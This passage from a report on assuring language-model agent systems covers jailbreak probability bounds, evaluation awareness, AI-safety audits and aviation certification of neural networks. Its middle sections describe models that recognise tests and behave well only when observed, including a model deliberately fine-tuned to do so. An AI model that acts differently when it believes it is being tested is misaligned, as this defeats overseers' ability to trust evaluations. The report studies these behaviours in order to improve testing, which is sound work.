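|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 25 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, the same for a bomb | 4 to 5% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, how to rob a bank | 9 to 12% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

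These bounds are far apart. For the bank robbery, p could be anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten. The upper bounds are high because each experiment generated only 1,000 tokens. The formula implies that they were calculated from between 11 and about 95 complete answers. Sampling 3,700 answers without finding a harmful one would lower the upper bound to one in 1,000.

A positive lower bound proves that the model can give a harmful answer. Even if the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million, an attacker who sends the same prompt a million times has a 63% chance of getting one. However, in at least three of the experiments, a crude program decides which answers count as harmful. For the Wi-Fi request, an answer counts as harmful if it names any of three tools, including Scapy, an ordinary library for analysing network traffic.

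In a team, each agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so a bound for one fixed prompt covers only the first step. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts, but a bound for the refund team would still depend on an assumption about which messages customers send. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and activations, which a retailer that rents a model may not get.

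### When a model can recognise a test

Sampling assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, another version of *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, argues that if a model has this ability, its behaviour in tests cannot identify whether it is aligned. The argument has three premises:

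1. The tester sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on a cue correlated with testing.
3. Two policies exist that behave identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and of the agent's responses. Both policies give each response with the same probability in every tested situation, so any given record is as likely under one policy as under the other. No analysis of the records can therefore show which policy the agent has.

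Suppose two refund agents pass all 3,000 tests. One always follows the refund rule, while the other follows it only when the order number has the format used in the test database.

The first premise is true of every test programme. The proof rests almost entirely on the third, which already states that the two policies agree on the tests, and the second gives a reason to think the third could hold. Without a cue, a tester who samples real cases at random will probably notice any failure that is common in deployment, as the 3/n bound shows. But a cue allows a failure to be common in deployment and absent from the tests, and running more of the same tests doesn't help.

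Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. The second agent has a defect and the third pursues a different goal, but all three behave safely in the tests.

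He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but not when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a policy on purpose. Neither this result nor the theorem shows how often such policies arise by accident.

One part of the argument gives testers a target. Let I be the amount of information that an agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and real use are equally likely beforehand. The probability of any kind of action can then differ between tests and deployment by at most

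√(2I)

If the observations carry no information (I = 0), behaviour in tests and in deployment must match. But the guarantee weakens quickly as I grows. The failure rate is guaranteed to be at most 0.001 higher in deployment than in tests only if I is at most 0.0000005, on a scale where complete certainty is about 0.69.

### How well models recognise tests

Current models are far from that target. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to be part of a real workflow. The model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

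The researchers report how often a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best, so later releases can probably do better.

An AUROC of 0.89 leaves a lot of room for a model to behave differently in tests and in real sessions. It implies that some cut-off flags tests at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher than real sessions. A model that used this cut-off to decide when to behave well could, for example, do so in 70% of tests but only 17% of real sessions.

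These scores measure what models can do when asked. They do not show that a model thinks about testing while it works, or that doing so would change its behavior. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Every model tended to judge sessions written by Claude as more realistic than those by GPT or Gemini, so the scores partly reflect writing style. A model could also hide its ability by giving wrong answers, which Li and colleagues did not test for.

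Developers also look for *verbalised* awareness, where a model writes that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the rate of verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the language model Beam did this at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

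There is also some evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. In both cases, information about testing made the models look safer than they otherwise would have.

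### Making tests harder to recognise

One reply is to remove the cues that reveal a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses recordings of the institute's own staff working with the coding agent Claude Code as a standard of realism. This lets evaluators separate cues in the environment, such as an oddly empty file system, from cues in the task itself. Engineers can fix the environment, but the task is harder to make realistic. Many of the risks concern high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models, so the assignment itself is good evidence of a test. A refund test is easier to disguise, since real customers ask for improper refunds every day.

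Testers can also build tests from deployment data. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having a new model write its own. The user's messages are then real, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that that model's style remained detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages. In recordings of a team of agents, the recorded partners also can't react to what the new model does.

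A retailer whose system is already running can more simply audit a random sample of real sessions afterwards. The agents cannot tell during a session whether it will be audited, so they cannot behave differently in the audited ones. If 3,000 random audits find no improper refund, the 3/n bound applies directly to that period. But any failure the auditors find has already cost the retailer money, so this method is unsuitable for harms that must not happen even once. The auditors must also be able to recognise a failure, and the bound may not hold for later months because customers may learn new tricks.

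Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can also reveal that it recognizes a test when its text does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers of this kind, using 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from tests. In every model examined, at least one layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7, although the models rarely wrote that they suspected a test.

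Li and colleagues describe several experiments in which suppressing the activations associated with awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests. A tester could run each test with and without this suppression and treat any drop in good behaviour as a warning. This only partly solves the problem, because the suppression may disturb other abilities, and a model may represent its situation in ways that the classifier misses. Santos-Grueiro accepts that evidence from inside a model could in principle distinguish policies that behave alike in tests, but considers it an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment. The method also requires access to the activations, so a retailer that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to run the comparison.

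## How strong the evidence of assurance is

The most direct way to test whether verification makes a system safer is to compare a verified system with an unverified one in real use. The retailer could send each customer at random to one of two copies of the refund team, one with formal checks at the refund tool and one without. Auditors who do not know which copy handled a case would count the improper refunds. If the checks cut improper refunds from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 2,000, the trial would need about 47,000 conversations with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A retailer with a million conversations a year could finish it in five weeks.

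Nobody appears to have published such a trial for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues cite the lack of randomized evaluations as one reason the evidence in this field is weak. Most published comparisons use simulated customers, so the retailer has to assume real customers behave similarly.

Even a large trial is too small to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Regulators conventionally tolerate such a failure in a large airliner at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or 100 years of flying by 10,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. Aviation therefore relies mainly on evidence about how engineers designed and checked a system.

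### Nine claims about language-model agents

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims from the 38 studies in their review. They used GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating how close a reported figure probably is to the one that more and larger studies would produce. "High" means the figure is very likely close, and "Moderate" means it is probably close but could be substantially off. "Low" means it may well be substantially off, and "Very Low" means it probably is.

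Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of these weaknesses:

- limitations of the studies, such as unreleased code or tests on a single family of models
- conflicting results between studies
- indirect evidence, for example from a simulation that differs a lot from real use
- imprecision, such as a single study or no confidence interval

Seven claims ended at Very Low and two at Moderate. Independent teams had not replicated the evidence for any of them at several sites.

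Every claim that a verification method works has the lowest rating. The two claims rated Moderate are not much help to someone who wants assurance. They are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2024 safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically correct temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time.

AgentProof is a program that checks the graph of steps in an agent workflow before it runs. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of the workflows its developers tested, but they tested only 18. If five of those had defects, the true share among similar workflows could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%.

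A claim rated Very Low may still be true. Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design, so a larger study would not change it, but it could change the estimate of how many tasks agents still complete. The ratings also do not reflect how old a result is. One Very Low claim concerns how often older models translated Planetarium's planning problems correctly. The figures may have been accurate for those models, but newer models do far better.

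The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the 38 studies and did not record individual exclusions. In September 2026, this reviewer and two co-authors repeated the search and independently screened the 37 titles and abstracts it returned. All three agreed on 32 of them, and their kappa was 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three raters would have excluded three of those 13 as off-topic. Those three are among the four studies cited for the Moderate claim about grammatical formulas. Nobody repeated the full-text screening or data extraction.

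The choice of starting level matters even more. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues started at High because a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring resembles a controlled study, and they advise stricter readers to lower every rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so starting there would also lower both Moderate claims to Very Low.

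Only two of the 38 studies in the review verify multi-agent systems, and both model the whole group as a single automaton. This can be sound if the automaton includes every order in which the agents may act, but neither study uses a logic that can express what some agents could achieve against the others. Of the seven checking and enforcement systems whose risk coverage Dantas and colleagues compared, only AgentProof covers multi-agent risks, and only partly. Dantas and colleagues list multi-agent verification as one of ten open problems and suggest approaching it with assume-guarantee contracts between agents.

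### What aviation has verified

Aviation regulators have decided for decades whether software is safe enough to fly. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers must trace every function of the software to a documented requirement and show through testing that the software meets it. Tracing is difficult for a neural network because no particular weight implements a particular requirement.

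The most thorough proofs concern the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues, who verified them in 2017, describe them as a compressed version of a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Current verifiers settle all the standard questions about these networks within minutes, but each answer covers only a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft that follow the advice will stay apart depends on a repeated loop of advice and movement, and the tool that Akintunde and colleagues built for such loops covered only a few seconds of flight.

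Runways are hard to define in pixels, so the evidence for neural networks that find them in camera images comes mostly from tests. In a joint research project, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a landing aid that uses a neural network. According to Daedalean, the FAA's 2022 report assessed the aid as a backup for other navigation systems. The project also examined whether a new development process could meet the FAA's aims for future certification.

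That process came from an earlier project between Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which led to the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W for machine learning:

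1. Write the requirements for the learned component and for its training data.
2. Train the network and check it on data it has not seen.
3. Implement the trained network on the aircraft's computer and check it again.
4. Verify the data and the learning process independently, then test the component against the original requirements.

The check in step 3 can reveal differences between the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft, such as those caused by rounding. No step requires a proof that covers every input. EASA calls the result *learning assurance*, which The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, defines as confidence that the training data are correct and complete and that the model performs well on new data.

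### What the rules require in 2026

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it expects from applicants. They should define the system's purpose and operating conditions, show that the data represent those conditions, test the model's performance and robustness, and monitor it in service. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs a workable role, with training and a way to override the system.

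EASA applies the same proportionality to AI tools that engineers use. A tool may not need qualification, a formal approval of the tool itself, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. By this standard, a language model that writes proofs might not need qualification, because a proof checker examines every proof, but one that judges whether a formula matches a company's rule probably would.

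These expectations are not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft concept paper that does cover reinforcement learning, as well as systems that may operate without a person present.

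The industry standard is also unfinished. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its machine learning standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

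According to The Air Current, the first version of the standard will apply only to frozen models that developers trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the correct answers. A frozen model stops learning once it is in the aircraft. The standard would not cover a warehouse robot's steering network that had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), even if the network were frozen. The committee's analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

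No regulator appears to have certified a learned component for aircraft on this kind of evidence. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a system from Daedalean and the US manufacturer Avidyne that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, the trade outlet AIN (2025) put the date at the end of that year and reported that regulators had completed two of four audits. Two months later, news came that Destinus would acquire Daedalean. The pilots' association AOPA reports that Destinus plans to use the technology in unmanned aircraft. No certificate seems to have been announced since.

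The delay does not reflect a lack of interest, since more than a dozen companies are working on AI-related products for cockpits, according to *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026). PilotEye was also not an especially ambitious test. Its developers sought approval at level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of rigour, and the pilot would still have decided how to respond to other traffic.

Multi-agent systems would need further rules. EASA's suggested questions for applicants concern one system and the people who use it, and none covers how several learned systems affect each other.

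### Combining proofs, monitors and tests

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the retailer wants to argue that its team never pays a refund that company rules forbid. The argument could have four premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The formula means the same as the company's rule | Review by people who know the rule, and tests on past refunds |
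| The refund tool rejects every call that breaks the formula | Proof about the tool's code |
| No agent can pay out money except through the tool | Proof about access rights, and a monitor on the bank account |
| The order records that the formula uses are correct | Audit of a random sample |

The argument needs all four. If the engineers are 90% confident in each, and the premises are independent, their confidence in the whole argument is

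0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. Without independence, the figure can be lower. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, so the chances add up to 40% and only 60% remains. In the best case, all four are false in exactly the same circumstances, and confidence stays at 90%.

These percentages measure confidence in the argument, not the chance that the team behaves well. Even if an order record is wrong, the team may never pay a forbidden refund, because no customer happens to exploit the error.

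If a flawless proof raises confidence in the second premise from 90% to 100%, the total under independence rises only from 66% to 73%, because the other three premises are as doubtful as before. To reach 99% without assuming independence, the engineers would need an average confidence of 99.75% in the four premises. An audit of enough records can justify such a figure for the last premise. For the first, the engineers must rely mostly on their own judgement, which is no more reliable when written as a percentage.

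A proof about more agents usually relies on more assumptions. Suppose a proof about a junction relies on one assumption about each of ten robots, and the operator is 99% confident in each assumption. If the robots' networks come from different suppliers, the combined confidence is about 90%. If all the robots run copies of one network and the assumption is only about that network, the proof relies on a single assumption and confidence stays at 99%, but if that assumption is false, it is false for all ten robots.

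An assurance case also shows what to recheck after a change. If the refund team switched to a new language model, the proof about the tool's code would still hold. The earlier tests would no longer support any premise about how the agents interpret customers' messages, so those premises would need to be checked again.

### When layers fail together

The arithmetic is different when any one of several safeguards can prevent the harm. Suppose a retailer has three checks for improper refunds, and each misses 10% of them. If the checks miss cases independently, only 0.1% of improper refunds get through all three. If they all miss the same cases, 10% get through, because the second and third checks catch nothing that the first missed.

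Even a small overlap between checks can let many more failures through. Suppose that in 2% of improper refunds, the order record is false and all three checks miss the problem because they rely on it. Each check still misses 10% of improper refunds overall, and its misses in the remaining cases are independent of the others'. About 2.05% of improper refunds now get through all three checks, roughly 20 times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. Making each check more accurate on the remaining cases would barely help.

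Proofs, monitors and tests often share a source of error, so they are less independent than they look. If all three use a formula that wrongly allows refunds to any payment account on file, the proof succeeds, the monitor raises no alarm and the tests pass even when a customer receives a forbidden refund. A language model that checks its own proposals tends to make the same mistakes in both roles. Agents that run copies of one network also share its errors, so a second robot is a poor safeguard in situations that the first one misjudges.

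Layers are more independent when they rely on different information. A runway camera can back up radio navigation because fog blocks the camera's view without affecting the radio signals. For the refund team, an auditor could judge a sample of cases using the company's written rule and the customer's documents, without seeing the formula. This check could reveal a mistranslation that the other layers cannot detect.

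A retailer has to run all the layers on the same cases and count how often they fail together, because it cannot work this out from each layer's separate miss rate. As with any test record, a low count would be weak evidence of protection against an attacker who looks for cases that every layer misses.

### Who will ask for this evidence

Outside auditors will soon examine some AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described an Illinois law of July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. At the federal level, Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by December 31.

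Both arrangements apply to AI companies, not to every business that uses their models. A retailer that combines three rented models to handle refunds does not become a frontier developer, and an audit of the models' supplier would not establish that the models work safely together. Developers also run groups of agents, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. It is not yet clear whether the federal commitments will require auditors to examine how such agents behave together, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027.
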